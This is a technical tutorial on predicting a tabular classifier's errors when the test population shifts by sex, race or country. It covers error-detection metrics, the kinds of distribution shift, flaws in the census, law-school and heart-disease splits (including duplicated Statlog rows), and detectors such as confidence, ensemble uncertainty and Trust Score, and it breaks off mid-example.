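# Predicting a classifier's errors when the test population differs by sex, race or country

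## What an error detector does, and what changes with the population

An error detector gives each prediction of a trained classifier a risk score, which should be high when the prediction is wrong. It is needed because a classifier returns an answer for any record in the right format, even for people unlike anyone in its training data, and often assigns high confidence to wrong answers. In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) removed the women from the training portion of a set of census records, trained classifiers to predict income from the men's records, and tested them on men and women together. The classifiers' output for a woman doesn't indicate that the training data contained no women. The error detector has to identify which predictions to distrust before anyone knows the true incomes.

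In this section, x is what the record holds about a person (age, education, occupation, weekly hours), y is the true outcome, here whether income exceeds $50,000 a year, and h(x) is the prediction of the base classifier h. The error indicator Z equals 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. A detector computes its score from x and the classifier's outputs. It has no access to y, and therefore no access to Z.

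The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the probability of the predicted class as a baseline for images, text and speech. If a classifier predicts "over $50,000" with a probability of 70%, this detector gives the prediction a risk of 0.30. Lahoti and colleagues compared this baseline with their own detector, Risk Advisor, which is a separate model of the classifier's mistakes, and found that Risk Advisor usually ranked errors better.

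### Scoring a detector on ten predictions

Here are ten invented predictions from an income classifier, sorted from most to least risky. The last column shows how many errors remain after a reviewer corrects that case and every case above it.

| Rank | Risk score | Predicted | Actual | Z | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | over | over | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | under | over | 1 | 1 |
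| 3 | 0.41 | over | over | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | under | over | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | under | under | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.22 | under | under | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.15 | under | under | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.11 | over | over | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.06 | under | under | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | under | under | 0 | 0 |

Two predictions are wrong and eight are right, which makes 16 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. Error AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of those pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. The error at rank 2 outscores seven of the eight correct predictions and the error at rank 4 outscores six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Burakov (2026), in *The Gini–Bayes Connection*, counts the pairs in a small credit-rating table. Of 1,900 pairs, the ratings order 1,192 correctly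 and 357 wrongly and leave 351 tied, for an AUROC of 0.72. These figures pool everyone, and the AUROC within one group can be quite different.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes precision and recall as a reviewer works down the list. Precision is the share of cases opened so far that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors found so far. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each error. Here, precision is 1/2 at rank 2 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average is 0.50. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a constant score gets an AUPR equal to the error rate, which is 0.20 here. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUPR, unlike AUROC, changes if successes rather than errors count as the positive class.

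If each correct prediction is duplicated, the list holds 16 right and two wrong. The AUROC stays at 0.81, since the detector orders 26 of 32 pairs correctly. The AUPR drops to 0.33, because the reviewer now has to open six files instead of four to find both errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which concerns errors by language models that operate software tools, counts it as an advantage that AUROC stays stable when error rates differ between models. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that AUROC makes a detector look better than it is when errors are rare. Both points hold, but AUROC's stability matters more when the population changes, because if a classifier does worse on women, even a useless detector gets a higher AUPR on them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an extreme case, in which AUPR typically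 peaks at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes. Dividing AUPR by the error rate, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The ratio is 2.5 on the original list and 3.0 on the longer one.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a detector's scores work for deciding which cases to refer to a reviewer first. In the version in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, the riskiest cases go first to an oracle, a reviewer who is always right, and a curve plots the errors that remain against the number of cases referred. For the ten predictions, the area under that curve, measured in errors times cases, is 5. Referring cases in random order gives a straight line from two errors to none, with an area of 10, and referring both errors first gives an area of 2. PRR is the share of the possible improvement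 over random order that the detector achieves, which here is (10 − 5)/(10 − 2), or 0.625. It is negative when the detector's order is worse than random.

That 0.625 equals 2 × 0.8125 − 1, and not by coincidence. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derive the average rate of undetected errors, taken over every possible number of referrals, for a classifier with accuracy a:

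(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

This PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, because AUROC is 0.5 for random order and 1 for perfect order, and the accuracy cancels in the ratio. Credit analysts call the same quantity the accuracy ratio, and Burakov shows the identity in that setting by counting pairs. When a study reports both AUROC and this PRR for the same predictions, as Lahoti and colleagues do, their agreement follows from the formula and is not additional evidence about the ranking.

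Other authors use the name PRR for slightly different ratios. Agnimo and colleagues reject the risky cases and average the quality of those that remain. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when language-model agents should defer, does the same but stops at 50% rejection. On the ten predictions, with a simple average over the possible numbers of rejected cases, the first variant gives about 0.78 and the second about 0.57. PRRs from different papers are comparable only if their definitions match.

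Neither AUROC nor the oracle version of PRR reflects a fall in accuracy, which is a problem when the population has changed. Suppose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% while the AUROC stays at 0.8125. By the formula of Traub and colleagues, the average rate of undetected errors rises from 5% to 12.5%. Any table of AUROC values for a new population should therefore include the accuracy too.

### Why calibration leaves the order alone

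Calibration rescales confidence to match observed frequencies, so about 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence should be right. A calibrated score is easier to interpret, but it is not necessarily better at finding errors. The usual methods apply one increasing function to every score, so the order of the risk scores within each of the 16 pairs stays the same. For example, halving every number in the risk column above leaves the AUROC, AUPR and PRR unchanged. Lahoti and colleagues left rank-preserving calibration out of their comparisons for this reason.

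The argument holds only if one strictly increasing function is applied to every risk score. Rounding scores into bins breaks this condition by creating ties. Using separate functions for men and women can move a woman's score past a man's, which changes the pooled AUROC even though the order within each sex stays the same. Shifting the probability of "over $50,000" can move some people across the 50% threshold, which changes their predictions and therefore the set of errors to detect.

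### Three ways a population can change

For a classifier, a population is a joint distribution of records x and outcomes y, which can be factored in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, distinguishes three kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

Covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of inputs, but leaves P(y | x), the probability of each outcome for a given input, unchanged. Suppose a law school starts admitting students with lower entrance-test scores, while the probability of passing the bar exam at each score stays the same. The classifier's error rate can still rise, because many of the new students may have scores at which the chance of passing is close to 50%, or for which there was little training data. Checking one column at a time can miss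 the shift, because ages and working hours, for example, may each keep their old distribution while their combinations change. The definition of covariate shift in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) allows for such cases.

Concept shift changes P(y | x). An income classifier trained on old census records would face it on records collected after two decades of rising wages, because people with the same job, schooling and hours would be more likely to earn over $50,000. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this kind of shift can arise where the classes depend on some frame of reference, and a fixed dollar threshold is one.

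Label shift changes P(y), the share of each outcome, but not P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome. For example, a heart-disease classifier might move from a cardiology ward, where half the patients have the disease, to a general clinic, where one in ten does. If a certain test result appears in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it in both places, a patient with that result has the disease with probability 0.8 on the ward. At the clinic, by Bayes' rule, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. A classifier that predicts disease from this result is therefore wrong for one in five of these patients on the ward and more than two in three at the clinic.

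The census case is covariate shift if sex is one of the columns in x, because the rows are then chosen by their features alone. *TAFFY* (2026), a model for tabular data, builds artificial covariate shifts this way, which leaves P(y | x) unchanged wherever the shifted data has rows. If sex is not a column, removing the women selects rows by something outside x. A man and a woman with identical records may have different odds of a high income, and the classifier has learned only the man's. A difference like this is concept shift, and it usually comes with some covariate shift.

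If sex is one of the features, removing women from the training population depends on the features alone, so the case looks like covariate shift. But the training population then has no records of women, so there are no training odds to compare with women's odds in the new population. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the standard measure of concept shift can take any value in this situation. It replaces that measure with one that matches each person in the new population to nearby people in the training population and compares the outcome odds of the matched pairs. Who counts as "nearby" depends on the chosen distance between records, and the comparison requires labels from both populations.

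Concept shift also limits every detector in this setting, because a risk score depends only on the record and the classifier's response to it. If women's records had the same distribution as men's and only the odds of a high income differed, women's risk scores would also have the same distribution as men's, even if the classifier made many more errors on women. No method can avoid this limit without labels from the new population.

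### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome. Two men of the same age, trade and working hours may earn $45,000 and $55,000. More records with the same features would not help a classifier tell them apart, but an additional feature might. Epistemic uncertainty arises when there is too little training data similar to a case, and more such data would reduce it. Lahoti and colleagues add a third source, model uncertainty, which arises when the classifier is too simple for the pattern in the data, such as when a straight boundary is used to separate a ring of points from those inside it.

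One standard way to separate the first two is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions using entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the rest is epistemic. If two models both give 50%, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so 0.92 bits are epistemic.

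The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty relies on disagreement between models to detect epistemic uncertainty. When the models all make the same error, they don't disagree, so a woman whose record resembles those of many men can get a wrong prediction with a low epistemic score.

### Wrong, unfamiliar, or worse overall

Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished two tasks that later work sometimes conflates. Error detection means predicting whether the classifier is wrong about a person, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means predicting whether that person comes from a population absent from training. In the census test, a woman surgeon whom the classifier correctly places above $50,000 is OOD but not misclassified, and a man with a borderline salary may be misclassified without being OOD. Both tasks use AUROC, but they count different people as positives. A score that depended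 only on sex and ranked women above men would have a perfect OOD AUROC of 1. If the classifier were wrong equally often for both sexes, the same score would have an error AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

Batch monitoring checks whether accuracy has fallen across a whole set of new people, usually before their true outcomes are known. This depends on the values of the risk scores as well as their order, so a ranking is not enough. If the scores in the table are taken as probabilities of error, their average of about 0.26 gives a forecast accuracy of 74%, compared with a true accuracy of 80%. Halving every score would raise the forecast to 87% without changing any ranking metric. Calibration makes such a forecast usable, although it does not improve error AUROC, but a calibration fitted on men's records may not hold for women.

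## Building a shifted test from census, law-school and heart-disease records

To build a shifted test, an evaluator trains the base classifier on one group of people and tests it on that group together with a second group withheld from training. The test needs both groups because a detector in use has to rank errors on familiar and unfamiliar people in a single list. Lahoti and colleagues built three such tests from public tables. The withheld group is women in the census test, Black students in the law-school test, and patients from hospitals outside the United States in the heart-disease test. In each case, the training and test data differ in more ways than the name of the withheld group suggests, and some of the heart-disease patients counted as foreign are probably from Ohio.

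### Census income: training on men

The census table, known as Adult or Census Income, contains records for 48,842 people from 1994 US census data. The label is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women and list 14 columns besides the label, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. In the full file, 9,918 of the men (30.4%) and 1,769 of the women (10.9%) have incomes above $50,000.

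Lahoti and colleagues put 70% of rows in the training set and 30% in the test set. On these counts, that split gives about 22,900 men for training, and about 9,800 men and 4,900 women for testing. The numbers are smaller if the evaluator drops incomplete rows first. Le Quy and colleagues dropped 3,620 incomplete rows, most of them missing an occupation or a type of employer, and kept 45,222. They note that other researchers keep every row or don't explain what they did, so two studies of "Adult" may not test the same people.

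In the census table, 30% of the men but only 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A rule that puts everyone below $50,000 is therefore wrong less often for women, so the withheld group can be the easier one to classify. The inputs also differ between the sexes. Le Quy and colleagues report that about seven times as many men as women work more than 40 hours a week, although the table has only twice as many men.

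The column that records a person's place in the household changes in a less obvious way. Nearly everyone with the value "Wife" is a woman, so a training set of men contains almost no wives. The usual encoding turns each value into its own yes-or-no column. A linear classifier then has almost no data for fitting the weight of the "Wife" column, and a decision tree gains almost nothing by splitting on it. This matters because nearly half of the wives in the table are above the threshold, compared with about one in ten women overall.

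If the sex column were deleted from the census table, the remaining columns would still help identify which people are women. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), an earlier study of the same census and law-school tables, measured how well a linear model can infer a person's group from the other columns and the outcome. It reports 84% accuracy for sex in the census table, where always guessing "male" would give 67%. Accuracy for race is 90%, only slightly better than always guessing "White", which would give about 86%. Both results somewhat overstate how well a detector could infer these groups, because the linear model could use the true outcome and a detector can't.

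Lahoti and colleagues don't state whether their classifiers had the sex column, so it is unclear whether their census test is pure covariate shift.

Removing the women also cuts the training set by a third, from about 34,200 people to 22,900. If a classifier then does worse than one trained on both sexes, part of the loss may come from having less data. An evaluator can check this by training a second classifier on 22,900 people of both sexes. But holding the size fixed has a side effect too. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* varied the share of women in a census training set of constant size, and the ordinary classifier ranked women's incomes less well as their share rose. The paper's explanation is that raising the share meant repeating women's records and discarding men's, which left less information in the training set.

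### Law school: one survey, several files

The law-school records come from a survey by the US Law School Admission Council (LSAC). It followed students who entered law school in 1991 until they took the bar exam, which they must pass to practise. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) is the original report. Researchers have since used several versions of the data, which differ in size and pass rate.

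*A Forked River Runs Through Law* (2014) gives the full cohort as 27,478 students, with bar results for up to five attempts. *Predictors of Bar Passage* summarizes the survey for 23,086 students, of whom 21,886 eventually passed. Le Quy and colleagues describe a file of 20,798 students from 163 law schools, in which the label records whether each student passed at the first attempt.

| Students counted | Number | What counts as passing | All | White | Other groups |
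|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a bar result | 23,086 | Passing eventually | 94.8% | 96.7% | 84.7% of all students of color; 77.6% of Black students |
| Version common in fairness research | 20,798 | Passing at the first attempt | 89.0% | 92.1% | 72.3% of all non-White students |

The two rows are compatible, since some students who fail on their first attempt pass later. But a rule that predicts "pass" for every White student is wrong for 3.3% of them under the first label and 7.9% under the second, so the second label leaves more than twice as many errors for a detector to find.

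Lahoti and colleagues report a file of 28,000 candidates and try to predict who would pass the bar exam. Only the full cohort is close to that size, but just 23,086 of its members have a bar result. About 4,400 don't, presumably in some cases because they left law school or never sat the exam. An evaluator who includes these students has to label them. If all of them count as not passing, the pass rate drops from 94.8% to 79.6%, and many of the "failures" are people who never took the exam. Lahoti and colleagues don't explain how they handled these students, or whether passing means at the first attempt or eventually, so anyone repeating the test has to decide both first.

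Datasets with the same name can also cover different people. The "Law School" data in *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) covers more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools, mostly from 2005 and 2006, and records admissions rather than bar results. It is easy to confuse with the bar survey because the paper also cites Wightman for its data, and Project SEAPHE, which supplied the applications, has distributed both datasets.

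In the race test, the classifier learns from White students and the test adds Black students, whose eventual pass rate is 19 percentage points lower. The inputs also shift, more clearly than in the census table. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, a linear model inferred a law student's race with 94% accuracy, compared with 84% for always guessing "White" in the file that Le Quy and colleagues describe. For sex, the accuracy was only 58%, and 56% of the students in that file are men. A test that withheld women from the law-school data would therefore shift the inputs much less than the census test does.

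The withheld group is small. Of the students with a bar result, 1,368 are Black, and 306 of those never passed. A 30% test split would include only about 410 Black students, about 92 of whom never passed. Since none of the Black students may be used for training, the evaluator can instead put all 1,368 in the test, apart from any set aside for later retraining.

### Heart disease: the country split

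The heart-disease records come from *Heart Disease* (1988), an entry in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository, which is a public archive. The entry contains four databases, from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. Patients count as having the disease if a major vessel has narrowed by more than half its diameter. The raw label runs from 0 to 4, and most experiments merge 1 to 4 into "disease".

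Lahoti and colleagues trained on Cleveland patients and tested on Cleveland, Hungarian and Swiss patients and on a set they call "UK statlog". They used the columns that the sets share. The counts below come from the documentation distributed with each set.

| Set | Patients | With disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 139 | 45.9% |
| Hungary | 294 | 106 | 36.1% |
| Switzerland | 123 | 115 | 93.5% |
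| Long Beach | 200 | 149 | 74.5% |
| Statlog | 270 | 120 | 44.4% |

Every row in the Statlog set matches a row in the Cleveland set, so Statlog is not a British set. Simmons (2021) found this in a master's thesis, *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, by merging the two sets and removing repeated rows. The two sets had nearly the same distribution in every column, and 33 Cleveland rows had no match in Statlog. The counts by sex are consistent with this, since Cleveland has 206 men and 97 women and Statlog has 183 men and 87 women, a difference of 23 men and 10 women.

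The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Heart)* entry names no country or hospital. It describes the set as "similar to a database already present in the repository" but in a slightly different form. The name comes from StatLog, a European project of the early 1990s that compared classification methods. The editors of its final book worked in Britain, which may be where "UK" came from.

Other researchers have also treated Statlog as a separate set of patients. A merged file that appeared on the data site IEEE DataPort in 2020 combines all five sets in the table, for 1,190 rows. A cleaned version on the data site Kaggle, the *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset*, removes 272 duplicates and has 918 rows. The four sets other than Statlog have 920 rows in total, so 272 duplicates would be expected if all 270 Statlog rows are copies and two rows in the other sets are repeats.

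Simmons is less consistent about the merged file, giving the share of duplicates as about 25% in one passage and about 40% in another. The 272 duplicate rows are 23% of the file. But the thesis also reports that removing all rows that matched Cleveland and all repeated records left 613 rows. Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach have 617 rows in total, and deleting both copies of two repeated rows leaves 613.

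Hasan, Sahid and colleagues (2024), in *Performance discrepancy mitigation in heart disease prediction for multisensory inter-datasets*, review a study that evaluated classifiers on Statlog and Cleveland separately. On both sets, its support vector machine reached 97% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation and 95% in ten-fold. If 270 of the 303 Cleveland patients are also in Statlog, matching scores are expected and do not independently confirm the classifier's accuracy.

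### What the overlap does to the scores

Lahoti and colleagues don't report how many patients each set contributed to their test, or whether they removed duplicates. If the foreign part held all 270 Statlog, 294 Hungarian and 123 Swiss rows, the Statlog patients, who are from Cleveland, would make up 39% of its 687 rows.

That limits how well any score can do at OOD detection. Take a score that ranks every Hungarian and Swiss patient above every Cleveland patient but can't tell Statlog's Cleveland patients from the others. It wins all the pairs with a truly foreign patient and half of the pairs with a Statlog patient:

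AUROC = (417/687) × 1 + (270/687) × 0.5 ≈ 0.80

So a perfect detector of foreign patients would appear mediocre. The study's OOD scores on the heart data, between 0.54 and 0.74, are all below this limit, and nobody can tell from them how much of the shortfall is due to the detectors. The study drew equal numbers of familiar and foreign patients for this test, but that doesn't help, because the expected share of Statlog rows among the foreign patients stays the same.

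The limit could be lower still. If 70% of the Cleveland rows are in the training set, about 189 of the Statlog rows are copies of training rows and 81 are copies of other Cleveland rows. A score that measures familiarity with the training data will rank those 189 as more familiar than the Cleveland test patients, who were not in the training set. If it does so perfectly, it puts every pair that includes one of the 189 in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops to about 0.67.

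The copies affect error detection too. A random forest often classifies nearly all of its own training rows correctly. If it were right for all 189 training copies, 80% of the other 81 and 70% of the Hungarian and Swiss patients, its accuracy on the "foreign" part would be 79%, although its accuracy on actual foreign patients would be 70%. Risk Advisor has a further advantage on the copies. It learns from the base classifier's errors on the training rows, so it has already been trained on each copied record and on whether the classifier got it wrong.

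Leaving out Statlog solves the problem. Hungary and Switzerland still provide 417 foreign patients, and Long Beach can be used separately to test a move to another American hospital.

### The Swiss patients and the reversed labels

Only eight of the 123 patients in the Swiss set are free of heart disease, so if a classifier predicts "no disease" for 40 of them, at least 32 of those predictions are wrong. A detector that assigned a high risk of error to every "no disease" prediction would therefore appear to work very well in Switzerland. In Hungary, where 64% of the patients don't have the disease, the same rule would flag mostly correct predictions, but pooling the two countries hides this difference.

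Cholesterol is also recorded as 0 for all 123 Swiss patients, which is impossible for a living person and means the measurement is missing. Simmons counted no such zeros in the Cleveland set and 172 in the 613 rows left over from the merged file, including 49 from Long Beach. If the evaluator leaves the zeros in, every Swiss patient is almost five standard deviations below the Cleveland average for cholesterol, and an OOD detector can identify them all just from how the hospital recorded missing data. If the evaluator replaces the zeros with the Cleveland average, that signal disappears, but the Swiss patients may look more like Cleveland's than they really were.

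The sex ratio also differs, with men making up 68% of the Cleveland patients and 85% of the 613 leftover rows. Changing the country in these data therefore also changes the sex ratio, disease rate and record-keeping, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Simmons found another problem in a popular Kaggle copy of the Cleveland data, which people had downloaded almost 200,000 times by March 2021. Its description defines 1 as disease and 0 as no disease, but the values are reversed. Simmons noticed the error because younger patients seemed to be sicker than older ones. In the same copy, 70% of the patients without chest pain during exercise were labelled as having disease, against 23% of those with it.

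If an evaluator trained a classifier on the original file and tested it on this copy, every correct prediction would count as an error and every error as correct. A classifier with 80% accuracy would score 20%. The detector's error AUROC would also flip, for example from 0.75 to 0.25, because the right and wrong predictions in each pair would swap roles.

### Larger tables: Folktables and TableShift

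In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt (2021) proposed a replacement for the Adult census table. Their software package, Folktables, uses the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to build five prediction tasks, covering income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. The income task has ten input columns and, for 2018, about 1.66 million people, 34 times as many as Adult.

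"Retiring Adult" criticizes the Adult dataset's $50,000 income threshold, which lies at the 76th percentile for the whole population but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore be accurate on women just by predicting that they all earn less than the threshold. With Folktables, an evaluator can repeat the sex test at several thresholds and see whether a detector's score depends on that choice.

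The package also allows splits by state and by year. Researchers can train a classifier on about 196,000 Californians and test it on people from any other state, with the same questions and codes in both. The mix of jobs and ages changes between states, and the relationship between these traits and income may change too, because a nurse with the same schooling and hours earns different amounts in San Francisco and rural Mississippi. A split by year keeps the place fixed while wages and prices rise. Comparing categories across years requires some care, since the Census Bureau revised its occupation codes in 2018 and a new code may not mean a new kind of worker.

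TableShift, by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a fixed group withheld from training. One task predicts diabetes from a national telephone survey and withholds people by race and ethnicity, and another predicts high blood pressure and withholds them by body-mass index. Intensive-care patients are split by type of insurance, and the hospital readmission task splits patients by how they were admitted. Other tasks split by region of the country, poverty level or school. Every task has one test set from the groups seen in training and another from the withheld group, so an evaluator can run the same classifier and detector on both. Some of the hospital data requires an application for access.

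Cleaning can also change outcome shares, as it did in the readmission records, which cover 101,766 hospital stays by diabetic patients in the United States. For fairness research, Le Quy and colleagues removed the 54,864 stays with no recorded readmission, among others, and kept 45,715. About 24% of those led to a readmission within 30 days, compared with about 11% of all stays. Their version tests predictions of whether a patient who returns will do so within 30 days, which is not what a hospital wants to know at discharge.

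Both collections have far more people than the three older tables and are the better choice for tests by sex, race or region. But all their data is American, so the Hungarian and Swiss heart patients remain useful for the country test despite their small numbers.

### Checking a split before using it

The order of these checks matters, because removing duplicates changes all the later counts, and the last check needs a trained classifier.

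1. Look for duplicates between the training set and each part of the test. Convert all files to the same codes first, since Statlog writes its labels as 1 and 2 and Cleveland as 0 to 4. Match on the input columns alone and then compare the labels of the matches. In a table with few columns, some identical rows will be different people, so compare the match rate with the rate of repeats inside a single set. When every row of one set has a match in another, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

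2. Compute the outcome share in each group and write down exactly what the label means. Include how many attempts or days it allows, and what happens to people with no result. Then check its direction against something well known, such as the rise of heart disease with age.

3. Count missing values by column and by group, including impossible values such as a blood pressure of 0. Decide how to fill them using the training set only. It is worth running the OOD test a second time without any column that is missing mainly in one group, to see how much of the score came from the gaps.

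4. List the categories that appear in the withheld group but are absent or very rare in training. Some of them reflect a real difference between people, and others only a new code for an old category, which the evaluator should translate. Check what the software does with the rest. Depending on its settings, an encoder may stop with an error or silently turn an unknown category into a row of zeros.

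5. Train the base classifier and count its errors and correct predictions in each group. The smaller of the two numbers largely determines how precise an error AUROC can be. By a standard approximation from Hanley and McNeil (1982), an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 20 errors and 103 correct predictions has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.88. With ten times as many of each, the interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.79. A set the size of the Swiss one can therefore reveal a detector that fails badly, but it can't separate two detectors whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

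## Choosing a detector: confidence, distance to training data, or a model of the errors

Once the split is ready, the evaluator must choose how to score each test prediction. One option is the classifier's own confidence. Another is Trust Score, which compares a record's distances to labelled examples of each class. A third is a separate model of the classifier's errors, such as Risk Advisor. The classifier's output sometimes limits these options. For example, a hospital can't use confidence scores if its purchased software returns only "disease" or "no disease".

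| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | What labelled data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Class probabilities or distances to the boundary | None after training |
| Random-forest uncertainty | The trees and the class counts in their leaves | None after training |
| Trust Score | The predicted class | A labelled sample, usually the training set |
| Risk Advisor | The predicted class, for the training records only | The classifier's training set |

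### The classifier's own confidence

In a two-class task, several confidence scores rank people in the same order. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a person's features, s = w·x + b, and predicts one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The distance to the boundary is |s| divided by the length of w, and that length is the same for everyone. A larger distance therefore means a higher probability for the predicted class and a lower entropy. Lahoti and colleagues used the distance for logistic regression and the probability of the predicted class for neural networks, but for logistic regression the two scores would have given identical AUROCs.

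Support vector machines are a slight exception. The sign of their output s also decides the class, but Lahoti and colleagues converted s to a probability with Platt scaling, which fits two constants A and B in 1/(1 + e^(As + B)). If B isn't zero, the 50% point isn't on the decision boundary, and two people on opposite sides of the boundary but equally far from it get different confidence scores.

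A classifier's confidence about people far from its training data depends on the type of classifier. Suppose a logistic regression has s = 0.1 × (weekly hours − 50), and nobody in its training data works more than 70 hours. It gives someone who works 60 hours a 73% chance of a high income and someone who works 90 hours a 98% chance, so its confidence keeps rising beyond the range of its data. In a support vector machine with the common radial kernel, each training record's influence on s fades with distance. Far from all the records, s approaches the constant b, so every remote case gets nearly the same confidence. Decision trees extend their predictions at the edge of the data to points beyond it. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, observed this on an artificial spiral-shaped dataset, where points outside the training range got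 the same prediction as the closest points inside it.

Most women in the census test are not remote in this sense, because their ages and working hours fall well within the men's range. The clearest difference is the sex column, if the table includes it, but that column has the same value in every row of a training set of men, so a decision tree can't split on it. A random forest therefore gives a woman the same confidence as a man whose other entries match hers.

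Confidence is probably a stronger baseline now than when Lahoti and colleagues ran their tests. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained to take a labelled table as input and predict new rows without further training. Across 160 classification tables, all 11 ranked ahead of older methods such as boosted trees on accuracy and on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. Ten also ranked ahead on calibration. The most accurate model, LimiX-2, ranked first on neither Brier score nor calibration, so the most accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have the most useful confidence. Zhao and colleagues split each table at random, so their results don't show how these probabilities behave on a withheld group.

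### Uncertainty from a forest or an ensemble

A random forest provides more than a single probability, because its trees can give different probabilities for the same record. In the method of Shaker and Hüllermeier's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), each tree assigns a new record to a leaf, the group of training records that followed the same path through the tree. If the leaf holds n people, k of whom earn over $50,000, the tree's probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep small leaves from producing extreme probabilities. A leaf with one man, a high earner, gives 0.67, a leaf with nine high earners out of ten gives 0.83, and a leaf with 98 out of 98 gives 0.99. The method then averages the trees' probabilities and splits the entropy of that average into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

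This split can mislabel uncertainty when leaves are small. If a record lands in a leaf containing only one man in every tree, and each of those men is a high earner, every tree gives a 0.67 probability of being a high earner. The total uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and because the trees agree, the formula counts all of it as aleatoric. But the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it is epistemic by definition.

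Shaker and Hüllermeier also propose a measure that avoids this. It scores every possible rate of high earners in a leaf by how well that rate fits the leaf's records. Epistemic uncertainty is high if both a rate well above one half and a rate well below it are plausible. By their formulas, a leaf whose only record is a high earner has an epistemic uncertainty of 1/3 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0, while both are practically 0 for a leaf of 98 high earners. Lahoti and colleagues took their random-forest baseline from this paper but don't say which of the two measures they used.

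Total uncertainty is better than epistemic uncertainty for ranking errors, because borderline cases produce errors too. Malinin and colleagues trained ensembles of ten boosted-tree models on several tables, including the census one, without withholding any group. On the census table, total uncertainty had a PRR of 0.72 and epistemic uncertainty 0.49. A single boosted model's probability also had a PRR of 0.72, so the other nine models did not improve the ranking.

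The order reversed for detecting unfamiliar records, where epistemic uncertainty had an OOD AUROC of 0.89 and total uncertainty had 0.52. However, those records were artificial, with numbers taken from a table about songs and random categories, so they were far less familiar than a woman's census record would be. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared ensembles from three boosting libraries and found broadly similar error-detection results, although plain entropy did relatively better with two of them.

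### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score, computed in two steps, that uses the classifier's predicted class but not its probabilities.

1. Within each class, measure the distance from every labelled record to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Drop the records with the largest distances, which may be outliers. Cross-validation sets the share to drop.
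2. For a new record, find the nearest remaining record of any other class and the nearest remaining record of the predicted class. Divide the first distance by the second.

A score above 1 means that the predicted class is also the closest one. A low score suggests a possible error, so an evaluator who wants a risk score has to reverse the scale.

Suppose a classifier predicts that a 40-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week earns over $50,000, and that the labelled data contains these three men near her. The distances count a one-year difference in age the same as a one-hour difference in weekly work.

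| Man | Age | Weekly hours | Income | Distance from her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 44 | over | 5 |
| B | 30 | 40 | under | 10 |
| C | 41 | 40 | under | 1 |

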